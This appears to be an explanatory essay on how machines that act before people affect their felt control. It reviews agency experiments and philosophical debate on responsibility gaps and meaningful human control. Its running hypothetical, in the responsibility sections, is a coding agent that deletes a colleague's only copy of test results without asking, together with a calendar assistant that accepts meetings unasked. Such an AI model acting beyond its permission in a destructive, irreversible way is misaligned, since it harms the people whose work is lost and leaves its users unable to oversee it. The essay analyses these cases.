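A white circle grew on the screen, and the participant had to stop it with the space bar before it turned red. As in the balloon game, she lost fewer points for stopping late than for stopping early, and lost the most for failing to stop the circle. Bobby was a program set to respond on 30% of the shared rounds, once the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size. A tone sounded as soon as either of them stopped the circle, and the circle changed colour 0.6 to 1.25 seconds later. The participant reproduced that interval and then rated her control over the outcome on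 a slider from 1 to 100. In some rounds she only watched the circle stop by itself, which gave a baseline for binding. The second experiment added rounds in which Bobby monitored her play but could not act.

| Condition | Control rating, experiment 1 (123 people) | Interval score, experiment 1 | Control rating, experiment 2 (102 people) | Interval score, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 0.98 | 71.6 | 0.89 |
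| Bobby watches | not tested | not tested | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63.5 | 0.91 | 62.0 | 0.84 |

People rated their control lower when Bobby could act, by about 5 points in one experiment and 10 in the other. When Bobby only watched, their ratings barely changed, and they were significantly higher than when Bobby could act. So a partner without a body can lower the sense of agency, but its presence alone is not enough, and its power to act seems to be what matters. As with Cozmo, individual differences did not help explain the effect. People who generally attribute human qualities to machines and animals gave much the same ratings as everyone else.

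Binding moved the opposite way. Intervals seemed shorter when Bobby could act, which is usually taken to mean a stronger sense of agency. Le and colleagues had not predicted this, so their explanations came afterwards. One is that a player who can leave the job to a partner has more of a choice about pressing the bar, and other research has found stronger binding when people have more options. Another is that the player's brain has a greater need to distinguish her own acts from someone else's.

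The evidence for the binding effect is weaker than the evidence for the ratings. Le and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, and they treat values between a third and 3 as inconclusive. The factor for stronger binding with Bobby was 2.3 in the first experiment and 3 with both experiments combined. They attribute the stronger binding to Bobby's ability to act, because binding when Bobby only watched did not differ significantly from binding when participants played alone. But it also did not differ significantly from binding when Bobby could act. The score for the watching Bobby fell between the other two, and the data don't show which of them it should be grouped with.

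The experiment also does not settle what binding measures. Participants who only watched the circle stop had neither intended nor caused it, so the stronger binding when they pressed the bar could come from intention or causation. The comparison between playing alone and playing with Bobby is better controlled. The press caused the colour change in both, so if the difference in binding is real, causation alone does not explain it.

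All these figures exclude the rounds in which the participant did not act, including every round in which Bobby acted first. Ciardo and colleagues' comparisons likewise use rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon. The results therefore concern a partner that could have acted first but did not. They apply to a driver who brakes when her car was about to brake, but they do not show how much control she feels when the car brakes before her.

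Leaving out these rounds may also have exaggerated the drop in ratings. Bobby acted only when the circle was already large, so it took over some rounds in which the participant was waiting to stop late and lose fewer points. The remaining shared rounds would then contain more early stops, which lost more points, and in the balloon game people felt less control when they lost more points. Ciardo and colleagues accounted for lost points in their analysis. Le and colleagues checked whether ratings depended on how often people acted and found no sign of it, but they report no similar check for points.

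### A finger that moves before its owner

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) tested how control feels when a machine does act first. Twelve people played the tapping game, in which electrodes on the forearm move the player's finger. A single electrical pulse made the ring finger tap at a random moment, from 200 milliseconds before the target appeared to 400 milliseconds after it. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling, so participants could not simply report when they felt a current. After every tap, they rated their control from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). This rating was about the movement, whereas Ciardo and Le had asked about the outcome.

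When the pulse came within 10 milliseconds of the target, the finger tapped far faster than any human reaction, and the average rating was 1.25. The average was 6.81 when the pulse came about 300 milliseconds after the target, but participants would have tapped by then anyway, so the device saved them no time.

Kasahara and colleagues looked for a compromise by fitting a curve to the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Let g be the gain, the number of milliseconds by which the tap beats the person's usual reaction time. The fitted sense of agency A is then

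A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g − g₀))), with k = 0.017 and g₀ = 77.6.

A is about 0.79 with no gain, 0.5 at a gain of 77.6 milliseconds, and about 0.2 at 160 milliseconds. The constant k sets how abruptly the feeling disappears, and it varied between participants. One participant had a k of 0.033, which means a sharp divide between taps that felt like her own and taps that did not. Another, with a k of 0.012, reported not always being confident about the ratings.

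Kasahara and colleagues chose a gain of 80 milliseconds because it gives equal weight to speed and agency. A typical reaction in their setup took 280 milliseconds, and the device needed 40 milliseconds to produce a tap, so the pulse has to come 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 milliseconds after the target. The 80-millisecond gain is a designer's trade-off, not a point at which people stop noticing. At that gain, the sense of agency on the curve is about half its full range.

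They tested the compromise on 12 new people. Participants felt significantly more agency with the pulse at 160 milliseconds than with a pulse at the moment the target appeared, but significantly less than when they tapped by themselves and the device gave them only a tingle. When they relaxed and let the device do everything, their average agency rating was 1.1. They tapped about as quickly in this condition as when they were trying to tap, so the current was producing the early taps in both cases, and trying added only the feeling of having done it.

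Kasahara and colleagues explain the pattern with three principles from the psychologist Daniel Wegner. A person feels that she caused an event when she thought of it just beforehand, the event matched the thought, and nothing else seems to have caused it. A pulse at the moment the target appears moves the finger before the thought has formed. One participant said of the earliest pulses, "it moves before I do". At 160 milliseconds the thought is arising, the finger does what the player was about to do, and the vibration hides the current, the other possible cause. Another participant reported not noticing the current at all on the taps rated 7, though the device had often been faster than the participant.

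The participants claimed those taps as their own, although the device made them. A person's confident feeling that she acted is therefore poor evidence that she did, at least within about a tenth of a second.

The result also depends on the game giving players nothing to choose, which Kasahara and colleagues did deliberately. Participants had agreed beforehand to tap every target as fast as they could, so when the current flowed, the device could pre-empt only the exact moment of the tap. It could not move a player's finger against her wishes unless she changed her mind about playing.

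### When the person has a choice

In *Whose touch is this?*, Tajima, Nishida and colleagues (2022) gave participants two possible moves by adapting the Stroop test, a standard psychological task that exploits the confusion between a word's meaning and the colour of its letters. An instruction, such as to touch the red colour or the blue text, appeared for 300 milliseconds. The screen then showed "blue" in red letters on one side and "red" in blue letters on the other, and participants answered with the ring finger of their left or right hand. In a trial run without electrodes, people took 516 milliseconds on average, roughly double a simple reaction time, and those who qualified for the main study got 77% right.

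In the main study, electrodes on both arms could move either finger, at one of seven moments between 100 and 600 milliseconds after the words appeared. Sometimes the device moved the finger for the right answer and sometimes the finger for the wrong one. The first touch counted, whoever made it. This gives four combinations, which Tajima and colleagues name as if the device gets there first:

| | The device picks the right answer | The device picks the wrong answer |
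|---|---|---|
| **The person picks the right answer** | Joint success | Forced failure |
| **The person picks the wrong answer** | Forced success | Joint failure |

When the person and the device picked the same answer, people were more likely to claim the touch as their own if it turned out to be right. When the two picked different answers, people's judgement depended only on which touched first, and they attributed the touch to the device if it was faster.

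Unsurprisingly, people can tell when the wrong hand moves. Cases where the person and device agree deserve more attention, because the device may act before the player has worked out the answer, and she may still feel that she gave it. In a joint success she loses little by this, since she would have answered the same way, but she can't tell from the feeling alone whether she decided. In a forced success, by contrast, the device improves her score by answering correctly when she was about to get it wrong, and she knows that the answer wasn't hers.

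A still simpler choice is whether to move at all. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago studied this choice using a device called Myo-Action. They asked 12 people to tap a sensor when a green light came on and to keep still when a red one did, which psychologists call a go/no-go task. Each person did it with two kinds of stimulation. One, like Kasahara's compromise, sent a current at a preset time, on average 179 milliseconds after the light, whatever its colour. The other, Myo-Action, sent a current only after detecting electrical activity in the person's own finger muscle.

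A machine can speed up a movement that the person has already begun, because a muscle's electrical activity starts some tens of milliseconds before anything moves. The nervous system also tends to activate small, slow muscle fibres before large, fast ones, while a current through the skin activates both at once, so the force builds up sooner. Myo-Action responds within about 0.3 milliseconds of detecting the muscle's signal. In a preliminary task with no decision to make, it cut the average reaction time from 199 to 175 milliseconds.

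After each go/no-go trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt in control of their action.

| | Myo-Action | Preset timing |
|---|---|---|
| Green light: tap | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Red light: keep still | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89% | 50% |

The preset device fired on every trial, and participants could rarely hold their finger back, so about half their responses were correct. Eight of the 12 said the device took away their control on red lights. Three lost interest in the task. One said there was no point in resisting "because it was gonna trigger", and another stopped paying attention.

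The gap between 6.1 and 1.5 is wide enough for 12 people to establish it. But on a red light, Myo-Action does nothing when it works properly, so the high rating comes mostly from people who kept still while the device was inactive, and the low one from people whose finger moved against their will. The ratings for green lights are a better comparison of two ways to speed up a tap, because both devices then moved the finger in the direction the person wanted. Myo-Action still rated higher, by 5.3 to 3.5, but it was slower than preset timing. The average tap took 242 milliseconds with Myo-Action, 232 with preset timing and 258 unassisted.

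Together with Kasahara's results, these numbers show that a device can take over a person's decision as well as her movement. When only one move is allowed, a well-timed pulse takes over the movement but leaves much of the feeling of control. When she has a choice, the same kind of pulse also takes over the decision, because it arrives before she has finished making it. Better timing cannot fix this. A pulse at 179 milliseconds works tolerably well when the light is green, but if she is going to keep still, a pulse that moves her finger is wrong at any time.

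Myo-Action avoids most of the problem because it starts from the user's own signal, but mistaken activations kept it from reaching 100% correct. Tanaka and colleagues counted these by asking users whether they had felt a current when they meant to keep still. This count doesn't distinguish activations caused by electrical noise from those caused by a tap that the user had begun but would have abandoned. In the second case, the device completes a movement that the user was about to cancel.

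Brain signals start earlier than muscle signals, so a device that uses them can act sooner, but they are harder to read. The Myo-Action paper mentions a 2024 system by Gehrke and colleagues that stimulates the muscle when it detects the brain activity that usually precedes a voluntary movement, an idea that goes back to Grey Walter's slide projector. The system preserved more of the sense of agency than earlier devices, but as many as 30% of its detections were false positives or false negatives.

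### Speeding up without moving anything

A machine can also leave the decision with the person by never moving her finger. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) held a magnetic coil against participants' heads and sent a brief pulse into the part of the brain that controls movement. The pulse was about a fifth weaker than the minimum needed to make a muscle respond. It was meant to make the brain cells readier to fire, so that the person would tap sooner once she decided to.

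Twelve people pressed a key as soon as they saw and heard a signal. They rated their agency significantly higher with a magnetic pulse to the brain than with muscle stimulation timed to give a similar speed-up. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the real pulse and a dummy pulse to another part of the brain, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 12.

It is less certain that the method speeds anyone up. The main statistical test found no significant difference in reaction time between the conditions, though an alternative analysis that accounted for trial-to-trial variation suggested a gain of about 8 milliseconds. The comparison may therefore show mostly that people feel in control when nothing moves their fingers. The researchers expect Primed Action to preserve the sense of agency when people have a decision to make, which is reasonable because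 the pulse can't produce a tap by itself. They did not test this, because they chose a task without decisions, which shows muscle stimulation at its best.

The study also gives a reason for caution about comparing ratings across experiments. Participants rated even carefully timed muscle stimulation lower in this study than in Kasahara's. The Primed Action researchers think this is because their participants compared it only with moving their own fingers, while Kasahara's had also experienced much cruder stimulation. They cite a 2024 replication in which ratings of the same kind of stimulation differed between two parts of one study. A 5 out of 7 does not represent a fixed amount of control, so the differences within an experiment are more informative than the scores themselves.

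### From finger taps to brakes and calendars

The stimulation studies are small and closely related. Preemptive Action, Primed Action and Myo-Action used groups of 12, mostly people in their twenties from the researchers' own institutions. Pedro Lopes is an author of all three and of the Stroop study. The partner studies are larger and come from different laboratories, but they found modest effects on ratings. In all of these studies, people pressed or tapped within seconds, for points or no reward, and could forget the result when the next round began.

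Automatic braking comes closest to these tasks in timing, but it takes over the decision and the outcome without moving the driver's leg. The muscle experiments therefore provide little evidence about how she will feel when the car stops, though they suggest that an early act may feel more like her own if it matches what she was about to do than if it surprises her. The partner experiments suggest that she may also feel slightly less in control when she brakes for herself.

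Software that works for hours is even less like the experiments. When a calendar assistant accepts a meeting, no part of its owner's body moves, and the intervals in binding experiments last only about a second. Ratings of control would be easier to collect. If the results with Bobby carry over, an owner who answers her own invitations will feel a little less in control of her calendar once she knows that the assistant might answer first. But Beyer's explanation depends on the effort of guessing a partner's next move while choosing one's own. Someone who has an afternoon to reply and can look up what the assistant is set to do may not have to guess.

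## Who is morally responsible for the machine's early act

A person may feel less in control of her calendar once an assistant can fill it, but that feeling doesn't settle who is fairly to blame for what is in it. Blame matters more when an early act hurts somebody. Suppose the folder the coding agent deleted over lunch held a colleague's only copy of a month of test results, and he wants to know whose fault it is. The developer says she never decided to delete anything, and the engineers who built the agent say they could not have known about the folder.

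### The argument for a responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* occurs when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004) introduced the term for machines that learn in *The responsibility gap*. He writes that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. Philosophers call these the *knowledge condition* and the *control condition*. Someone who serves poison from a jar labelled "sugar" has an excuse because she did not know what it was, as does someone whose arm is jogged by a stranger, because she could not control the movement.

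Applied to the folder, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The developer had neither control nor foresight, because the agent deleted the folder before she had considered whether to keep it.
3. The people who built and supplied the agent had neither, because they did not choose this deletion and could not have predicted it.
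4. The agent is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias thinks it is clear who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does, because the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user. If a user burns her house down with a candle that works normally, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes as it runs. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it was installed. The wait was not exactly a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

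In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. He considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejects each option. Since he also holds that somebody must be able to answer for every death in a just war, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias instead thinks people will not give up learning machines, so moral practice and the law will have to change.

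Neither Matthias nor Sparrow was writing about pre-emption, and the problems they discuss only partly overlap with it. An emergency brake with a fixed trigger distance acts before the driver chooses, but it is quite predictable, so it doesn't create the responsibility gap Matthias describes. But pre-emption gives the person a better excuse than Sparrow's officer has, because the officer had handed the choice of target to the machine, whereas the developer expected to decide about the folder herself.

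### Blame that goes back to an earlier choice

The developer had no control over the deletion when it happened, but she may have had some earlier. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may be too incapacitated at that moment to meet the conditions for responsibility. We blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this move back to an earlier choice *tracing*. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that tracing can also clear a person. If somebody secretly drugged the driver's tea, we blame that person instead.

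With machines, the earlier choice is usually to switch one on or to give it permissions. Van den Hoven has argued that a pilot should check before a flight, or have someone check for him, whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility comes from having skipped the check. The developer could likewise have found out whether the agent deletes files without asking. Her excuse is poor if she gave it every permission to save herself a few clicks, but good if she had read on the settings page that it would always ask.

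Gap theorists reply that an earlier choice makes a person responsible only for what she could foresee when she made it. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to artillery. An officer who orders long-range fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that this comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and Sparrow thinks blaming him becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

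The strength of this reply depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the harm. The drunk driver does not foresee which pedestrian he will hit, or on which street. The developer need not have foreseen the loss of this particular folder either, as long as she could foresee that a program with permission to delete files might delete something valuable, and that risk is not hard to see.

The reply is stronger when the kind of harm is unexpected. Matthias imagines a robot pet that adjusts its own walk, learns that galloping saves its battery, and injures a small child in a collision. The parents could have expected it to bump into the furniture, but they could hardly have expected it to start galloping. Tracing therefore covers only the dangers that obviously come with a permission, which probably include most deletions and unwanted meetings.

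### Failing to stop the machine

People can also be responsible for what they fail to do. Roughly, a person is culpable for failing to stop a machine when they had a duty to stop it, knew or should have known that it was about to do harm, and could have stopped it in time without unreasonable burden. Someone who walks past the developer's screen and sees a deletion in progress may have no duty to stop it, but a colleague who promised to keep an eye on the agent does.

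The driver rarely meets these conditions. If her car brakes hard for a plastic bag while a lorry is close behind, she may have less than a second in which to notice the mistake and override it. The owner of the calendar meets them more often. If she read at noon that the assistant would accept an invitation at five, and she knew that accepting would let a friend down, she can't excuse herself by pointing out that the assistant sent the reply. (Whether people can in practice use such a veto window in time is a separate matter.)

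Being able to act includes being psychologically able. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt, discuss phobias as an excuse. An agoraphobe may see that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, and still find it extremely difficult. Supervising a machine can be difficult for the much more ordinary reason that people struggle to watch something closely for hours when it almost never goes wrong.

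In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode ran over and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its human operator could have intervened. Prosecutors charged her, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The car failed to brake rather than acting early, but the operator's failure to intervene was the same kind of omission as a supervisor's failure to stop an early act. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think blaming only her is too simple. Uber chose to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and the Arizona authorities let it do so because they wanted to attract technology companies. An operator also becomes a scapegoat if nobody has studied whether people can do her job or trained her to do it.

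A supervisor who fails to intervene may also not be responsible for the harm itself. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to help. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have prevented him from reaching the child. They hold that he is to blame for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, since he could not have. Suppose the developer sees the deletion begin and does nothing because she dislikes her colleague, but the stop button would not have worked anyway. She behaved badly, but on this view she is not to blame for the lost results.

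A stop button that works too slowly supports the gap theorists' case, because nobody can be blamed for the damage even if people can be blamed for inattention. Matthias lists situations in which nobody can supervise a machine effectively, because it has information that the supervisor lacks or handles too many variables too fast, like the controller of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. Sparrow expects that air combat will often require decisions faster than a human can make them. Where they are right about the speed, the only omission that can be culpable is an earlier failure to limit what the machine could do, so the question is again one of tracing.

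### An intervener who never acts

Part of the developer's excuse is that she could not have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that a person can be responsible even when that is true.

In Harry Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will make Jones decide on it and do it. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the action, because Black would have made him do it otherwise. Yet Jones seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there, since Black played no part in what he did.

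The driver is in a similar position when she brakes for a pedestrian and the car would have braked if she hadn't. If the system never fails, she could not have let the car hit the pedestrian, but she still deserves the credit for braking. If Frankfurt is right, people in the balloon and circle games were also fully responsible when they stopped the balloon or circle themselves, although having a partner made them feel slightly less in control.

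Critics, among them Robert Kane and David Widerker, have raised a dilemma about how Black knows when to step in. He must act before Jones decides, so he needs some sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, then something earlier already determined it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise, and the case no longer shows that a person can be responsible without being able to do otherwise, as Frankfurt intended. Real devices fall under the second case, because systems that predict movements from brain activity are wrong often enough that their users could still do something else.

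The dilemma is a serious problem in the debate about free will but a minor one here, since nobody on either side thinks that a driver loses credit merely because her car was ready to brake. Responsibility depends on how the act actually came about, and Fischer and Ravizza built their theory on that idea.

### When the intervener does act

If Black does step in, Jones is no longer responsible, because his decision comes from Black's interference and not from his own reasons. A machine that acts early also removes the person's responsibility for the act, at least at that moment. But while Black makes Jones decide, the car brakes without interfering with the driver's thinking, so she has made no decision to brake.

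Black also intervenes only when Jones is about to disagree with him, while a helpful machine often intervenes because it expects the person to agree. Suppose the developer had already decided that morning to delete her colleague's folder out of spite. At half past twelve the agent, which has no information about her plan, deletes the folder to free disk space. She would have deleted it herself within the hour. Is she to blame for the deletion?

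The developer is to blame for her plan, and her colleague would have good reason to resent her if he heard of it. But the plan did not cause the deletion. If two people independently set out to poison the same man and one kills him first, the other has not killed anybody. Some philosophers hold that luck cannot affect how much blame a person deserves, and they may say the developer is as bad as if she had pressed the key. Even then, she deserves blame for what she resolved to do rather than for the deletion. She might also have changed her mind over lunch, but the agent acted before she had the chance.

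Her position is worse if the agent acted because of her intention. Perhaps she had written "delete his results folder" on a to-do list, and the agent read it and deleted the folder. If she knew that the agent carries out whatever it finds on the list, she in effect gave an order. If she thought of the list as private notes, she intended the result but did not knowingly cause it, and her blame for the loss depends on whether she should have realised what the agent would do.

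The same reasoning applies to praise. A driver whose foot was already moving toward the brake when the car braked deserves credit for being alert, but she did not save the pedestrian.

### The people who built and supplied the machine

The engineers are right that they could neither control nor foresee the particular deletion, but they could control and foresee whether the agent would delete things without asking. Somebody usually decides when a program may act without approval. The makers of the calendar assistant can't predict that it will accept a meeting next Thursday, but they decided that it could send acceptances without confirmation. This is the decision that matters most for pre-emption, and whether a product waits for approval is one of the more predictable things about it.

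Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise hold that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time.

Sparrow offers two defences of the programmers. If they have openly acknowledged that the machine may attack the wrong target, whoever deploys it anyway takes over the responsibility. And if the machine learns from experience, it may act in ways they could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Matthias describes the same loss of control as gradual. A traditional programmer writes every line and can find every error, but the designer of a neural network can't read what the network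 has learned. If a system keeps learning, its designer can't test it conclusively either, because it changes after the test. Finally, an autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault long after anyone could have intervened.

The comparison with parents is weak for products on sale, because a company can set permissions on the agent it supplies, while parents can't set them on their adult children. The reply is more convincing if the machine also learns *when* to ask. A calendar assistant might ask every time at first, then gradually stop as its owner approves more of its suggestions. Its makers could not then predict which meeting it would first accept without asking, although they chose to let it learn when to ask.

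Sparrow's point about acknowledged limitations creates a different difficulty. The terms of use warn that the agent makes mistakes and that users should check its work, but the developer bought it so that she wouldn't have to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version, in which the programmers know what the weapon can't do but assume that the commanders will use it sensibly. The commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do, because nobody has trained them properly. No single person both understands the machine and feels responsible for it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a gap. One could object that several people are still to blame, since the programmers should have thought about the users and someone should have trained the commanders. That objection succeeds when one of them could reasonably have been expected to know better.

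Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, also propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This would at least establish who has to answer, pay or resign. It also softens Sparrow's complaint that it is unfair to blame an officer for things he couldn't control, because this officer agreed to be held responsible. But his agreement does not make him guilty. If a director of the software company promised to answer for every lost file, the colleague would get an explanation and perhaps some money, but he still would not have found anyone who had wronged him.

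### Whether the machine can answer for itself

Sparrow rejects blaming the machine because of what punishment requires. If someone is responsible for a crime, it must at least make sense to punish him, and on the theories Sparrow finds most plausible, punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, restrain it or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be of little use for sparing soldiers' lives, because we would have to mourn its loss as we mourn theirs.

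Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child soldier makes enough of his own decisions that his commander doesn't fully control him, but the child doesn't understand enough to be responsible for what he does. Sparrow expects machines to remain in this condition for the foreseeable future.

Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and, as his title suggests, does not think it settles the matter. One reply is that responsibility does not require the capacity to suffer. People blame companies, although a company has no feelings apart from those of its members. Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about the options, and has control over which one it takes. In 2021 Christian List extended this argument to artificial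 intelligence. If a system met the same conditions, we could hold it responsible too.

A gap theorist can reply that a fine or a scandal hurts a company's owners and staff, which gives them a reason to change the company's conduct, whereas a program has no members to hurt. The coding agent would also probably meet Pettit's conditions only in a thin sense. It can list considerations for and against deleting a folder and change course when a user criticises it. But its explanation of the deletion may not describe what led to it, and the correction may not last beyond the conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, it is tempting to say that current systems have only preferences and no real values, since they can't reflect on their values or change them.

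The claim that the machine can't deserve blame is currently the argument's hardest premise to overturn. Much of the resistance to it also has an awkward practical side, because blaming the machine is convenient for everyone who might otherwise share the blame.

### Four gaps

The colleague might find someone to blame and still be owed something else. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility gap" covers four different problems, which the table distinguishes with examples of early acts.

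| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the deletion |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the act to the people it affects | The developer can't tell her colleague why the folder is gone |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to citizens | Software stops a benefit payment before a caseworker has looked at the file, and the private firm that wrote it keeps its workings secret |
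| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers think only about how much time the agent saves |

Early action is especially likely to open a gap in moral accountability, because the machine acts before the person has finished weighing her reasons. This can be a loss even when nobody is harmed. If a friend asks the calendar's owner why she is having dinner with somebody else on Thursday, "my assistant accepted" explains how the dinner was arranged but gives him no reason for choosing it.

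Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think these responsibility gaps existed before learning machines. Large organisations have always caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which no one person was clearly to blame. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the gaps as new and intractable, and they think better design of machines and institutions can reduce them.

### Whether gaps matter

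Some philosophers accept that there may be gaps but deny that they are a serious problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in 2016 that when a bridge collapses although everybody involved took reasonable care, we regret the accident and don't insist on a culprit. They think the same attitude is right for machines that reduce the overall risk, minimize the risk to each person, and fail as rarely as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object that this answer comes close to begging the question, because people are still arguing about what reasonable care means for artificial intelligence, whereas engineers already know what it means for a bridge.

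Others doubt that responsibility gaps exist, or that anyone has shown where they are. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues from the several ways people hold one another responsible. They attribute an act to someone's character, ask for reasons, or impose a sanction, and when one of these responses is out of place, another may still be appropriate. Peter Königs asked in 2022 when exactly gaps are supposed to occur, and why they would be bad if they did. His second question is difficult for gap theorists. If the developer kept sensible backups, the makers tested the agent properly, and a freak combination of faults destroyed both the folder and the backups, it is unclear why this should trouble anyone more than if lightning had destroyed them.

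One possible answer is that lightning serves nobody's purposes, whereas the agent deleted the folder while doing a job from which the developer and the agent's makers both hoped to gain. The colleague may therefore reasonably want more from them than sympathy. But on this ground he can claim only compensation and an explanation, and neither requires anybody to be guilty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to be careful, and that victims may turn on a scapegoat. These are good reasons to want fewer gaps in responsibility, but they apply just as much when the harm comes from a careless office.

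John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by passing it on to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Passing the choice to a machine is easier on people than passing it to another person, because no human being then has to carry the guilt. Haklidir (2026) summarises the idea in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* by saying that the gap relieves people of a burden.

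This has some appeal for a driver whose car must hit either a cyclist or a child, because she would have had no time to choose well and might have reproached herself for years. It has much less appeal in the cases of the folder and the dinner invitation, because those choices aren't tragic. There is also a risk that people will arrange to be pre-empted. An owner who can't face turning down one of two friends might leave the invitations unanswered until the assistant picks one. She would then have chosen to let it pick, so responsibility would trace back to her.

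### Meaningful human control

If responsibility gaps come partly from how people design and use machines, better design could prevent some of them. The leading proposal is *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but not on what it meant. Human presence alone wasn't enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has little control.

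Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their definition from Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if she has *guidance control* over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that she would act differently in a good range of cases where there was a strong reason to. The process must also be her own, meaning that she understands that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and call the resulting necessary conditions tracking and tracing.

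**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

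A calendar assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose it accepts a tenth invitation from a sender because its owner accepted the previous nine. She accepted those because they concerned a project that has since ended. The assistant was following the sender's name when her reason was the project, so it wasn't tracking her reasons even on the nine occasions when it would have been right. The coding agent fails the test if it would have deleted the folder whether it held old log files or the only copy of a month's work, and it fails even if the folder happened to contain rubbish. An agent that looks for a backup and stops when there isn't one tracks at least that reason.

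**Tracing** here requires more than an earlier choice to blame. At least one person who helps design or uses the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for it. The calendar's owner qualifies if she knows that the assistant replies without asking and accepts that people will treat its replies as hers. An engineer who knows the software thoroughly but thinks every acceptance is the customer's responsibility does not qualify, and neither does a customer who takes responsibility for her calendar but believes that the assistant always checks with her. If those are the only two people involved, the assistant is outside meaningful human control, however well it behaves.

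The developer could meet the condition for the coding agent by learning what it can delete and accepting that her colleagues will come to her when it deletes something. Its makers would have to help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers have an obligation not to make this kind of checking unduly difficult for users.

The account requires a "sufficient" response to reasons but leaves people to set the threshold for each use. It also doesn't specify whose reasons count. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to make the tracking condition more usable for cars that drive themselves part of the time. Such work has to begin by listing the people whose reasons the car should respond to, including lawmakers and other road users as well as the driver.

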